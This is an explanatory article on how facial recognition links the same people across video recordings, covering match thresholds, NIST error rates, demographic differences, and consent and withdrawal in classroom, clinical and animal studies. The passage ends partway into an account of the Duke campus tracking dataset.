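# Facial recognition in video analysis tools: following the same people across recordings, the surveillance risks and the safeguards

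## How video software recognises the same person on different days

Facial recognition software finds a person in video recordings by comparing faces. These programs often have a face filter, which lets the user pick a face and see only the moments in which it appears, whether in one recording or several hundred. Researchers want to follow study participants across recording sessions, such as lessons, clinic visits or days of footage from one camera, without spending weeks watching and taking notes. Police forces, councils and companies want to follow people in streets, stations and shops in the same way.

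Much of the dispute about the technology concerns recordings that are kept after their first use. Consent is a person's free and informed agreement to a particular use of data about them. Purpose limitation, a rule of data protection law, bars an organisation from collecting data for one stated purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond its original purpose. Cameras also record bystanders who are not subjects of the study or service, such as a parent at the classroom door whom nobody asked for consent.

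### From a single frame to many sessions

The first step is detection, in which a neural network scans each frame and marks each face with a rectangle. The program then rotates and scales each face so that the eyes sit in a standard position. Small faces have too little detail for the later steps. Milestone Systems' *How face recognition works and how to use it responsibly* (2025), a guide from the company behind the BriefCam video analysis program, sets the minimum at 40 by 40 pixels, or about 20 pixels between the eyes.

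Next the program links detections in neighbouring frames into a track, which follows one person through a continuous recording. Tracks break easily, for example when someone turns to the window or another person walks past, and the software then starts a new track for the same face. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, give the example of a woman who is visible for a whole clip but whom the software finds three separate times. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the main public tests of face recognition. Unlike a photograph, a track holds many pictures of the same face, so the software can pick the sharpest and most frontal ones or combine several.

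A second neural network computes a face template from the chosen pictures. The template is a list of numbers, commonly a few hundred, that represents the face. Developers train this network on very large sets of labelled photographs until it produces nearly the same list for two pictures of one person and clearly different lists for pictures of two people. No single number in the list stands for a feature such as a wide nose or close-set eyes. Templates also have no common standard, as Grother, Ngan and Watson point out in *NIST Symposium*, a set of teaching slides, so an operator who switches to a better algorithm has to recompute every template from the original images.

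Comparing two templates is simple by contrast. Many systems treat the lists as arrows in a space of several hundred dimensions and take the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. Other systems rescale the result or use another formula. Milestone describes the output as a "probability-based match score", but Grother and colleagues at NIST correctly warn that scores are neither probabilities nor percentages and that each vendor uses its own range. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) shows two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from the company Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72 and one from Paravision scored it at 0.4118, and both scores indicated a strong match.

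The software treats two faces as the same person when their similarity score is above a match threshold, which the system's owner chooses. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the software wrongly accepts, but it also makes the software miss more genuine matches. No threshold removes both errors, because some pairs of lookalikes score higher than some pairs of poor photos of the same person.

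The last step links tracks across sessions. If the program has a gallery (a stored set of face templates), it compares each track's template with every entry and assigns the track to the best match above the threshold. Without a gallery, it can compare the tracks with one another and group similar ones. Both methods produce an index of when each person appears, which the face filter searches.

### Verification, identification and re-identification

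Verification (1:1) compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or a passport gate checks a traveller. The person usually cooperates and knows the check is happening. Identification (1:N) compares a face with a gallery of N people to find out who it is, and the person may not know about it.

Identification searches can run with or without a score threshold. Police investigators often run them without one. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, such as eight, ranked by score, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them is the right person. This kind of search always returns candidates, even when the person sought is not in the gallery. A search with a threshold returns only candidates who score above it and may return none, which makes it suitable for automatic use.

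Re-identification means recognising that the same person appears in different recordings, with or without knowing their name. Milestone calls it N:N because the software may compare every face in the footage with every other, and recommends it for measuring how long visitors stay, how often they come and how they move through a building.

The software can match faces live or afterwards. In live use it compares faces as the camera records them and raises an alert, so staff have seconds to judge the match. Milestone concedes that live use carries a higher risk of false positives and needs stricter controls. Retrospective search runs on stored footage, which leaves time for review. Unlike live use, it can also cover recordings made years before the owner bought the software, so people filmed by a camera that could only record become searchable once the software is installed.

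### A history without a name

To measure how often a visitor comes back, a shop must recognise that visitor on each return. This requires a record of one individual, even if nobody has attached a name to it. Re-identification still sounds like the mildest of the three operations, and Milestone presents it that way by calling the templates "anonymous signatures", a description that lawyers and engineers contest.

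In a classroom, the software might record that a person it labels Group 17 attended ten of twelve lessons, sat at the back from the fourth week, spoke to Group 9 more than to anyone else and left early twice. At this point nobody has named Group 17. Then someone with access to the system takes a team photograph from the school's website, with a caption naming every player, and runs one face through the program. If it matches, the player's name is attached to the record of all ten lessons, including those recorded months before the photograph was taken.

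Grother describes a gallery search as associating images with arbitrary metadata. In Grother's example gallery, one entry reads "Bob on LinkedIn", another is an unknown person seen in London on a certain date, and a third is a named passenger on a certain flight. A photograph that supplies a name is usually easy to get. Grother notes that social media, weddings, conferences and company websites all provide faces, while usable images of fingerprints and irises are much harder to find. Deleting the list of participants' names from a project therefore does little to protect them while the groups and templates remain, because their faces can still be matched to named photographs.

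### Forty pupils in twelve lessons

At a false match rate of 0.1%, or one in a thousand, the software would make about 19 wrong links in a study that filmed 40 pupils in 12 weekly lessons. This assumes that it compares each face with a gallery of the same 40 pupils and has one clean track per pupil per lesson. The software then compares each face with the entries of 39 other pupils, so each lesson produces 40 × 39 = 1,560 comparisons between different people and about 1.6 wrong links.

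A teacher could correct 19 errors across 480 pupil-lessons in an afternoon. If the software instead compares the same 40 faces with a gallery of 10,000 people, the size a city's schools might build up between them, it checks each face against 9,999 strangers' entries. That makes 399,960 comparisons between different people per lesson, and the same algorithm and threshold now produce about 400 wrong links.

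| People in the gallery | False match rate | Wrong links per lesson | Wrong links in 12 lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 1.6 | 19 |
| 40 | 0.001% | 0.016 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 400 | 4,800 |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 4 | 48 |

The chance of a wrong match for a single face also grows with the number of strangers it is compared with. If f is the false match rate and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a face wrongly matches at least one of M strangers is 1 − (1 − f)^M. At a false match rate of 0.1%, that is 3.8% among 39 classmates and over 99.9% among 9,999 strangers. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of the agency's findings on age, sex and region of birth, cautions that this calculation holds only for programs that search by making separate one-to-one comparisons. Some algorithms search differently, so their error rates need to be measured directly.

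The table counts every wrong pair above the threshold. A program that keeps only the best match will make fewer errors with these pupils, because a pupil's own entry usually scores higher than a classmate's. This doesn't help with bystanders who have no entry in the gallery, such as a visiting parent, because any match for them is wrong. Broken tracks raise the count. Three tracks per pupil per lesson mean three times as many comparisons and, at 0.1%, nearly five wrong links per lesson.

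Grouping without a gallery produces even more errors. Twelve lessons make 66 pairs of lessons, and each pair contains 1,560 comparisons between different pupils, for a total of 102,960. At a false match rate of 0.1%, that gives about 103 wrong links. If the program groups any tracks that share a link, one wrong link can be enough to merge two pupils' histories.

A stricter threshold that cuts the false match rate a hundredfold reduces wrong links with the gallery of 10,000 to 4 per lesson, as the table shows. It also misses more genuine matches, and how many more depends on the pictures. With photographs taken at a border desk, it can miss few. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that an algorithm from Iris ID, placed a little above the middle of NIST's one-to-one ranking, missed 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. In the classroom, the same miss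 rate would mean missing about 5 of the 480 pupil-lessons.

With poor pictures, limiting false alarms can make the software miss many more people. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a software vendor's account of NIST results from March 2023, covers photographs from immigration kiosks, where people look down at a touchscreen, much as pupils look down at a desk. When NIST checked only whether the right person came first in the list, the vendor's algorithm missed 5.10% of them. With a threshold that limited false alarms to 0.3% of searches, it missed 24.12%. Over the 480 pupil-lessons, those rates would leave about 24 gaps in the record without the threshold and 116 with it. The miss rate of the most accurate algorithm in that test rose only from 3.87% to 4.77%. These searches ran against 1.6 million people, which requires a far stricter threshold than 40 pupils would, so the figures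 exaggerate the gaps a school would see, but they do illustrate how much the choice of algorithm matters.

Human checking corrects some of these errors, and it works best with small groups. Grother rates software far above people at comparing unfamiliar faces, but thinks people may be better with faces they know well. A teacher reviewing 19 doubtful links among 40 familiar pupils has far less to check than an analyst reviewing 4,800 links among strangers, and is better able to judge each link.

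### What NIST's tests found

On good photographs the best algorithms now make very few errors. In the 2023 round the leading entry missed 0.12% of people in a gallery of 12 million police portraits, with false alarms again held to 0.3% of searches. Since then, accuracy has improved mainly on harder images. Klare (2025), speaking for the vendor ROC in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, found one-to-one accuracy on police portraits largely unchanged over three years, while errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs had fallen about 1.5-fold. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced first place in NIST's latest one-to-many round for police portraits, including the gallery of 12 million, and for visa and border photographs, where it had cut its errors by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement has no absolute error rates, so it is better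 evidence of improvement than of the accuracy a user should expect.

Grother's summary, from June 2026, is that a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is within limits. Those limits are wider than most people would guess. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched with later and earlier snapshots. Leading algorithms ranked him first, with a high score, when given a picture in full profile, one taken in deep shadow and a driving licence photograph 17 years younger than the portrait.

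Faces are harder to recognise in video than in photographs, because people in video move, look away and stand far from the camera. In 2024 NIST ran 31 algorithms from 11 developers on footage of people who mostly weren't paying attention to the camera, and compared the best results with those from 2015. The table shows the share of people in the gallery whom the best algorithm missed when its threshold allowed the stated number of false alarms across all the footage.

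| Footage | People in gallery | False alarms allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate, one webcam | 48,000 | 1 in 18 minutes | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area, two webcams | 4,800 | 1 in 48 minutes | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena, consumer cameras | 480 | 200 in 7,995 minutes | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse, professional cameras | 48,000 | 10 in 2,883 minutes | 35% | 5% |
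| Public space, mixed old and new cameras | 4,800 | 10 in 600 minutes | 26% | 1% |
| Television journalism | 935 | 100 in 699 minutes | 62% | 20% |

The fall in error rates on the concourse and in the public space matters most for surveillance, because these are ordinary places that people walk through. Today's software can probably find people in old footage whom the software of 2015 would have missed. Television footage is still difficult because faces often appear at steep angles and the gallery pictures were also informal. Distance also limits recognition. With long lenses and cooperative people, it worked at 300 metres even through heavily turbulent air, but got much worse from 650 metres.

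These rates overstate how well a face filter would work, because Hom and colleagues counted a person as found if any one of that person's tracks scored above the threshold. In their example of the woman with three tracks, only one track passes, but NIST records a success. That measure suits a police officer who wants to know whether someone was in the station, but a researcher who wants every minute in which a pupil speaks would lose two of the three tracks. The evaluation also excluded re-identification, so it did not directly measure how well software groups unnamed people across days.

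Poor footage causes more false matches as well as more misses. Grother compared a face only 32 by 24 pixels with a larger picture of someone else and got a high similarity score. Turning the head to the side also increased both kinds of error. A false match rate measured by a supplier on frontal portraits may therefore be too low for the back row of a classroom, where faces are small and half turned away.

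Ageing makes people harder to recognise over the years, most of all in childhood. Grother reports a test in which a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police, looked for travellers in a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. After ten years, it missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males whose gallery photographs dated from their early teens. Recognition was best for people who were between 30 and 60 when the gallery photograph was taken, and some other algorithms did much better throughout. Ageing would not matter over twelve weekly lessons, but a study that follows children from 12 to 22 would have to update its gallery along the way.

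Differences in error rates between demographic groups complicate the 40-pupil calculation more than any other finding. Misses vary between groups by a factor of about three, mostly because of bad exposure or a camera at the wrong height, and better photography reduces them. False matches can vary by a factor of a thousand even when the photographs are excellent, according to Grother and colleagues. False match rates are higher for women, for the very young and the old, and for people from East Asia, South Asia and Africa, although some algorithms from Chinese developers have their lowest rates on East Asian faces. One possible cause, according to NIST, is that the training photographs include too few people from some groups.

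A match threshold that works well on average can work badly for one group. Grother charted searches by dozens of algorithms, each with a threshold that gave one false alarm in 500 searches. The results he marked include one false alarm in 16 searches for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for East European men. Another algorithm, with a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000, was tested on one-to-one comparisons of men aged 20 to 35. It wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two men born in Vietnam about once in 1,600.

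The pupils in a class are about the same age and often share a region of origin, so their faces are more alike than those of people picked at random from a mixed population. They are also young, and Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to confuse children under 13, as well as twins and siblings. If the false match rate in this class were ten times the supplier's figure, the 19 wrong links would become about 187. A research team can find the actual rate only by labelling a few lessons by hand and counting the wrong links.

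### Body, clothing and gait

Faces are often not visible in video, but software can use the rest of a person's appearance instead. The method is broadly the same as for faces. A network turns a picture of the whole body into a template and compares it with others. These templates depend heavily on clothing, bags and build, so they are useful for linking tracks within a day but unreliable once people change their clothes. Milestone classes clothing colour, accessories, height and movement as "soft" biometrics, which can narrow a search but cannot single anyone out on their own. It suggests using them when the picture is too poor for face recognition.

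Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. The software takes a person's outline from successive frames and computes a template from how the shape changes through the stride. It can therefore work from behind and at a distance, though a heavy coat or a bag may alter the result. Xiaoming Liu, of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, describes work in this area under BRIAR, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA for recognising people far away. FarSight, one of the BRIAR finalist teams, combined face, body and gait. A newer model, SapiensID, handles face and body together.

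Combining traits matters more than how well any one of them identifies a person. If a woman's face is clear for two seconds at a station entrance, the software can match it to a gallery, then follow her red coat from camera to camera all afternoon, through dozens of tracks that show only her back.

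## Studies that use face recognition to follow their own participants

Research is a relatively low-risk setting for filtering video by face, because participants know about the study and have normally signed a consent form. But a form that covers filming may not cover face matching.

### Why researchers need to know who is who

A study of how people change has to observe the same person at least twice. If a class asks more questions in June than in January, the increase could be the same size whether every pupil has grown bolder or only two have. Patidar, Ngoon and colleagues (2024) argue in *ClassID* that individual records help show whether students participate equally.

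The other reason is cost. Van Heerden, Leppanen and Worthman (2020), in *Emerging Opportunities Provided by Technology to Advance Research in Child Health Globally*, describe specialists who review videos of carers and young children frame by frame, a method too expensive to use on whole populations. In some university science classes, observers mark a sheet every two minutes to record what students and instructors are doing. Adeika, Abiodun and Owolabi (2024), in *Transforming Pedagogical Assessment*, plan to have software recognise 26 such activities, with face recognition as one processing step. They had begun collecting data but had no recognition results yet. Recognising activities doesn't require face recognition, because an observer can record that students are asking questions without recording which student is asking. They would need to identify students only for their further aim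 of tailoring teaching to individuals.

Privacy rules can make hand-coding even more expensive. In a study of physical activity, 161 people in Oxfordshire wore cameras that took a picture about every 20 seconds. In *Reducing Annotation Burden in Physical Activity Research Using Vision-Language Models*, Schönfeldt, Maylor and colleagues (2025) explain that labelling is slow because only trained researchers may see pictures this sensitive. They tested image models that run on a local computer. The models recognised sitting and other sedentary behaviour well in Oxfordshire, but their agreement with human labels fell sharply on a second group of 111 people in Sichuan. A team that wants to replace its coders therefore still has to code some footage by hand to check the software on its own participants.

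Studies can sometimes link a participant's records without face recognition. *Characterizing Questioning Patterns and Student Engagement Through Contextual Analysis* (2026) connects attendance records, answers to classroom polls and a later survey through students' email addresses. A one-way function turns each address into a code, and the same address always gives the same code, so the records can be linked without showing who the student is. This works well for survey rounds, where people can type in an address. Face recognition becomes useful when footage is the only record of a person.

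### Classrooms

*Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom* (2021) is a study of how engaged particular students were on different days. The researchers ran a face detector on footage from two cameras and picked several pictures of each student they intended to study. The software then computed a face template for every face in the footage, compared it with those pictures and built tracks for the chosen students. This produced over 15 hours of usable material from 30 sessions, while earlier classroom studies of engagement had used as little as 4 minutes of video. The 15 hours include only the stretches in which detection and recognition both worked, so a school can't tell from this figure how much of each lesson the method would lose.

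A gallery needs several pictures of each person, because a single frontal portrait is a poor match for a pupil who is looking down. In *Long-term Human Participation Assessment In Collaborative Learning Environments Using Dynamic Scene Analysis* (2024), the software takes one image from every 30 frames of a participant's video, groups similar images into clusters and keeps the real picture closest to the centre of each cluster. It does this once per participant, then looks for those faces in the group recordings. Because the gallery starts out as a set of photographs, deleting a participant's data should include deleting those photographs.

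Patidar and colleagues measured how well linking works in real classrooms. Their system aims to follow students without identifiable data or sensors on each student. Within a session, it gave 98% of students a unique identifier, and over 15 sessions it made 3 multiple assignments, against 167 for the older method. Linking across sessions was harder. With attendance data, 85% of its links were correct in three courses, against 44% for the best previous approach. The remaining errors, about one link in seven, are serious for a study of change, because every wrong link mixes one student's behaviour into another's record and makes the two look more alike.

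Face recognition can also connect video to much more personal data. *Automated Visual Attention Detection using Mobile Eye Tracking in Behavioral Classroom Studies* (2025) uses eye-tracking equipment worn by the teacher and a small amount of face data per student to work out which student the teacher is looking at. The researchers tested the software in four classroom situations. They want it to help compare teachers' attention with students' success, self-concept and personality traits. A student who agrees to appear in a teacher's field of view may not expect the recording to be linked to a personality questionnaire.

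Some teams avoid identifying students. *StuArt* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tracks hand-raising, standing, sleeping, yawning and smiling, and records the results by seat number. This works well as long as students keep their seats, though anyone with the seating plan can match the results to names.

### Office workers at their own computers

Ferreira, Marinheiro and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Challenges in Video-Based Health Monitoring*, followed 46 office workers for three months through the cameras in their own computers to build a dataset for detecting stress. Software estimated heart rate, blinking and emotional state from each worker's face. They call this facial recognition, but describe only measuring faces, not matching one against another. The team had no need to match faces because each participant worked at their own computer and sent in their own data.

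The software kept no video. It stored encrypted measurements on the worker's computer, and the worker decided whether to submit them. This gave participants much more control than a camera on the office wall would have, but the study collected only about 114,656 minutes of data out of an expected maximum of 720,000, a loss of 84%. A webcam can serve only one program at a time, so measurement stopped during video calls. It also worked poorly when people turned to a second monitor.

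Ferreira and colleagues estimate the loss at 42%, assuming four hours of active computer use a day. That figure is hard to reproduce, because 46 people working four hours a day for 65 working days would produce 717,600 minutes, almost exactly the maximum used to calculate the 84% loss. The 84% figure is safer to plan with.

### Checking who takes a trial drug

Some participants in drug trials don't take their pills and hide it. Bain, Shafner and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Novel Artificial Intelligence Platform on Mobile Devices*, cite an HIV prevention trial in which about 90% of the women said they were taking the drug, but about 70% had no measurable amount in their blood. Their own study tested AiCure, a smartphone app that recognises the patient's face and the pill, checks that the patient swallows it, and records the time. The face check is a one-to-one verification.

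The test was part of a 24-week trial of a drug for people with schizophrenia. Ten of the 31 American sites took part, with 75 patients. The app was chosen by 53 patients, and the other 22 chose to have someone watch them take the drug at least three times a week. The researchers measured how often blood samples contained the drug. Among patients who received the real drug and gave samples, the average was 89.7% for 28 app users and 71.9% for 15 patients under observation.

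This is weak evidence that the app works better. The patients picked their own method, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 37.7 percentage points, which includes zero. Seventeen of the 53 app users left the trial early, while all 22 of the others finished. The app's record of doses also agreed poorly with the blood tests (a correlation of 0.33), and AiCure staff co-wrote the paper. A later review, *Digital interventions in medication adherence*, presents the 17.9-point difference without these reservations. It also reports 100% adherence against 50% in an app trial in stroke patients, but that trial had only 28 participants. Neither trial separates the effect of the face check from the effects of reminders or of knowing that one is being filmed.

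Two details of the app matter for consent. First, it raises an alert when someone seems to have enrolled twice. If it does this by face, it must compare each patient with all the others, and a consent form that promises only a check of the patient's own identity would not cover that. Second, staff reviewed videos, without names attached, for signs of cheating such as spitting out the pill, and the system flagged 19 of the 53 app users.

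### Thirty years of chimpanzees

The chimpanzees of Bossou in Guinea are a good example of what researchers can learn when they can identify individuals over decades. *BossouChimpanzee* (Schofield, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive of over 1,200 hours of video from 1988 to 2018. Researchers put stones and oil palm nuts in a forest clearing and filmed the chimpanzees cracking the nuts. They also kept a written log of which animals were present at each session and when.

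The team has now released about 74 hours of footage from six years between 2000 and 2013, covering 23 named individuals. To label the faces, researchers drew boxes around heads in 3,707 frames and trained a detector on them. They ran the detector over the footage, and a tracking program linked its detections into tracks. An expert who knew the animals then looked at the first, middle and last frame of each track and gave the track one name, which took only hours in total. The release includes 12,560 face tracks containing 7.3 million face boxes. Other researchers have since trained face recognition models on these labels.

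A male chimpanzee called Jeje, born in 1997, appears in all six years, from about the age of 3 to 16. Such records let researchers study how young chimpanzees learn to use a hammer stone by watching skilled adults, and how efficiency changes with practice and old age. One team used automated face recognition to map the group's social network. Little of this would be possible without identifying each animal, because a yearly average can't show whether individuals improved or whether the skilled ones survived. Only three chimpanzees were left in the group by 2022, so nobody can repeat the recordings.

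Much of the value came from analyses that nobody could have run when the filming began. That is also true of old recordings of people, who, unlike chimpanzees, can be asked. (Wildlife cameras sometimes film people too, without asking them.)

### What to tell participants

The consent form in *Youth Ending the HIV Epidemic (YEHE)*, a protocol for a study that uses the AiCure app with young adults with HIV, explains risks and benefits, states that refusing won't affect the person's care and allows participants to withdraw at any time. A study that uses a face filter needs to explain more. In the study of 40 pupils and 12 lessons, parents would need to know that software will turn each child's face into a list of numbers and use it to find the child in every lesson. They should also know who keeps these templates and for how long, whether the software company receives a copy and whether anyone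 will compare the templates with photographs from outside the study. The form should say that the software will sometimes attribute one child's behaviour to another, and list any test scores or questionnaires that the team will attach to the video.

Adding the filter after filming is harder. A pupil who would have sat out lesson six can no longer do so, some families will have moved away, and a promise in the original form to keep the data anonymous may no longer be true. The researchers in the AiCure trial followed a better order. They introduced the app in a protocol amendment, offered patients a choice of method and used the app only from then on, although 12 patients had already been taking the drug for 6 to 20 weeks. A team with old recordings can similarly write to participants and build the gallery only from those who agree.

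No settled rule covers such cases. Van Heerden and colleagues say new methods strain existing ethical frameworks, so researchers and ethics committees often decide case by case.

### Children, refusals and dependence

Parents consent on behalf of young children, so a study that follows children for years will eventually include teenagers who never agreed to take part themselves. The study also has to update its gallery of reference images as the children's faces change, and each update is a natural time to ask the children for their own consent.

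Refusals are difficult to handle because a camera films the whole room. *Toward Scalable Co-located Practical Learning* (2026), which filmed student teams of four, recorded and kept a session only when all four members had agreed to filming and to future research use. This is the cleanest rule, but it only works for small groups. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, everyone agrees in 66% of teams of four but only 1.5% of classes of 40.

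In larger classes, researchers have to film around the pupils who refuse. Seating these pupils outside the camera's view protects them best, although it also lets everyone see who refused. Leaving them out of the gallery protects them less, because the software still has to compute a template from a face to find out that it isn't in the gallery. In the 2021 engagement study, the software computed templates for all faces, including those of students whom the researchers did not intend to analyse.

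False matches can also cause the software to track a pupil who refused. If one pupil in a class of 40 refuses, the gallery holds the other 39. At a false match rate of 0.1%, with one track per lesson and independent comparisons, the chance that the software mistakes the refusing pupil for a classmate at least once in 12 lessons is 1 − 0.999^468, or 37%. A stricter threshold with a false match rate of 0.001% lowers this chance to below half a per cent, but the software will then fail to recognise more of the pupils who agreed.

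People also find it hard to refuse someone who has power over them. A teacher who collects the consent forms will see who hasn't signed, so somebody else should collect them. The teacher's access to the results matters as well. In *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* (2026), software rated the engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration of ten students in a lesson. It stored no video or identifiable face pictures and labelled the results with anonymous numbers, but the instructor kept the list linking numbers to students. An outsider could learn very little from such data, but the instructor, who may be marking the students' work, can find out who looked bored.

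The same applies to employers. Ferreira and colleagues doubt that employees can consent freely to monitoring, and they note that the European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. *Did you know this camera tracks your mood?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) mentions a Swedish high school that was fined in 2019 for taking attendance by face recognition, even though it had obtained consent. The later section on European law covers whether consent is legally valid. Participants' dependence is a reason for researchers to offer them a real alternative. The patients in the AiCure trial could avoid the app only by having someone watch them take their pills, so all 75 accepted some extra monitoring.

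### Withdrawing after the software has learned a face

When a participant withdraws, removing their data is harder in a study that uses a face filter than in a questionnaire study, where researchers can delete a row in a table. The data is in the gallery pictures, the template, the index of when the person appears, any copies that other teams hold, and the footage, which also shows other people. The template is easy to delete if the team has kept track of it. The footage usually isn't, because deleting the recording of a lesson with 40 pupils removes the other 39 too. Researchers can mask the person instead, but somebody first has to find them in every session, and the quickest way to do that is to run another face search.

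The recognition method affects how completely a student's data can be deleted. The teacher-attention study tried several ways of assigning faces to students. One of them, k-nearest neighbour, stores the examples, so the team can remove a student's entries directly. A random forest learns rules from all the students together, so the safe course is to retrain it without the student who left. Retraining takes minutes for a single class, but it may be impossible for a large model that another laboratory has trained on shared footage.

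Researchers should therefore tell participants before filming what withdrawal can achieve. In the consent form, they might promise to delete the template and index within a week and to mask the person in stored recordings, and explain that they can't recall published results. If filming continues, the software will detect the same face in the next lesson and compute a new template, unless the team also keeps that pupil off camera.

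### Separate permissions and archive access

When one signature covers every use, people have to accept the most intrusive use to take part in the least intrusive one. It's better to ask for consent to each use separately.

| Permission | What it lets the researchers do | What they can do after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Film the person in named sessions | Keep the person out of the camera's view |
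| Linking | Compute a face template and find the person in other sessions | Analyse each session on its own, or link by hand if the person accepts that |
| Sharing | Give the recordings to other teams on stated conditions | Share only counts and notes |
| Later reuse | Use the recordings for new research questions | Ask again, or delete the recordings when the study ends |

*A survey of U.S. public perspectives on facial recognition technology* (Katsanis, Claes and colleagues, 2021) covered 4,048 American adults in late 2020. Only 46.5% found it acceptable for scientists to use face recognition to link different sources of data for health research, making this one of two uses, out of eight, without majority support. In a hypothetical health study with optional parts, 22.0% would have provided neither DNA nor facial images. About 70% were very or somewhat concerned about their privacy if a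 health study used and shared video of their faces, but only 47.4% felt the same about data derived from facial images. A face template is derived data that can identify a person, so some respondents may not have been worried enough. The survey also described open, restricted and closed arrangements for research data, and none attracted a majority.

Archives apply such choices through levels of access. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 1,208 short clips of young children, most of them with their carers, from three collections with different rules. The first consists of public YouTube videos that anyone can watch. The second, CHILDES, belongs to TalkBank, an archive of recordings from many separate studies, and users must register to see the videos. The third comes from a coaching programme for parents, where carers gave consent both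 when they enrolled and for research, and only the programme can grant access.

Huynh and colleagues kept to these levels when they published their own work. For the first two collections, they released their notes, their questions and the location of each clip, but no video. They released nothing from the third and did not run it through outside companies' AI models. About 87% of the clips and questions are available to other researchers in this form. Nobody outside the programme can repeat the results that depend on the remaining 13%.

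These levels control who can open a recording, but not what they do with it. A registered user with ordinary software could run a face filter on the videos. To guard against this, an archive would need to record whether each participant permits linking recordings of the same person, and make users agree to respect that choice. Consent is weakest for public videos, because a parent who put a clip on YouTube may never have considered that it could be used for research.

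### How acceptance depends on purpose

Zhang and colleagues studied how people feel about video analysis in the places where they encounter it. In 2019 they recruited 123 adults in and around Pittsburgh to use a phone app for ten days. When participants visited a place such as a shop, gym or library, the app described a plausible use of cameras there and asked how surprising and how comfortable they found it, whether they would want to be notified, and whether they would allow it. Participants had to answer two questions about the details of the scenario before continuing. The study covered 16 purposes for video analysis and collected responses to 2,328 scenarios.

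Purpose had the strongest association with people's answers. Close to 70% would have allowed ordinary security cameras without any analysis, but barely 20% would have allowed face recognition that rates employees' productivity. Compared with plain cameras, the odds of refusal were 5.5 times as high for using a face in place of an identity card, 23.5 times as high for predicting productivity and 29 times as high for predicting health. People were not significantly more likely to refuse petty crime detection or anonymous counting than plain cameras. Attendance tracking, which is close to what a classroom face filter does, was among the uses that surprised people most and made them least comfortable.

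People reacted in much the same way to advertising that identified them and to advertising based on anonymous estimates of traits such as age or race, although the researchers had expected a bigger difference. Three of the ten people interviewed saw the anonymous kind as profiling. Research teams that describe their tracks as anonymous may therefore not satisfy participants.

The sample was small, young and well educated, and 82% had no children under 18 living with them, so the results can't be generalized to parents. Participants also judged descriptions, and academic research was not one of the 16 purposes. The survey by Katsanis and colleagues fills part of that gap. In both studies, many people who accept a camera do not accept everything that software can do with the pictures.

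### Does agreeing to be filmed cover face matching?

Researchers who add a face filter late in a study can argue that they don't need new consent forms. The participants agreed to a study of their behaviour, and coders already had to recognise the same faces from one lesson to the next to record which pupil did what. On this view, the software only speeds up the same work. If it runs on a computer without an internet connection, it may also protect participants, because fewer people watch them.

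The Bossou recordings support part of this argument. An expert named the individuals by eye, and the software applied those names across thousands of frames. With enough time, the researchers could have produced the same list of who was present by hand. Similarly, in a class where every pupil has agreed to individual coding, a table of who spoke in which lesson contains the same information whether a person or a program filled it in.

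The argument leaves out the template. A coder remembers some faces for a while and can't pass that memory on, but a template is a file, and anyone who copies it and has the same algorithm can search other recordings for that child, including recordings from outside the school. The software also has to process the faces of the pupil who refused to take part and the parent at the door before it can discard them, whereas a coder can ignore them.

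Speed can also do harm. Hand-coding takes so much work that researchers usually code only what their question requires. When a search takes seconds, a team can follow one pupil through hundreds of hours of recordings because someone had a new idea or a head teacher asked. Participants who agreed to filming may have relied on researchers coding only what they needed, without thinking about it. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study, who was willing to give up some privacy for public safety, still wrote that data collected for one reason is "expected to stay within that original use".

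Consent to filming can reasonably cover face matching when the form described individual coding across sessions, the gallery contains only people who signed the form, and the team deletes the templates once the index is finished. Few studies that add a face filter years later will meet all of these conditions. Even when a study does, researchers can write to participants before switching the filter on, which takes little effort and lets anyone who understood the filming differently say so.

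## Campus recordings at Duke and Colorado that became data for recognising people

Most participants in the studies described so far knew that researchers were filming them, but at Duke University in North Carolina and the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, researchers recorded people walking to class. Both teams turned the pictures into a dataset in which each person has a number and most pictures of that person are labelled with it. Laboratories use such datasets to train recognition software and compare programs. The students therefore helped to build tools for following other people, and anyone with a copy of the data can also search it for the students.

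### Eight cameras around Duke Chapel

One day in March 2014, a team under the computer scientist Carlo Tomasi ran eight cameras for 85 minutes in the open space around Duke's chapel. The team chose a time between lectures, when the paths would be busy. According to *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces*, in the student newspaper The Duke Chronicle, the recordings contained more than 2 million frames showing around 2,000 students. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the work.

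The team wanted to improve software that tracks many people at once across several cameras, which has to recognise someone who leaves one camera's view and enters another's a minute later. The campus was a hard test because people lingered in the blind spots between cameras, carried umbrellas or rode bicycles. The researchers published the recordings in September 2016 as DukeMTMC, with labels showing which person was which. *Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking by Hierarchical Clustering* (2017) counts more than 7,000 single-camera tracks of over 2,000 people.

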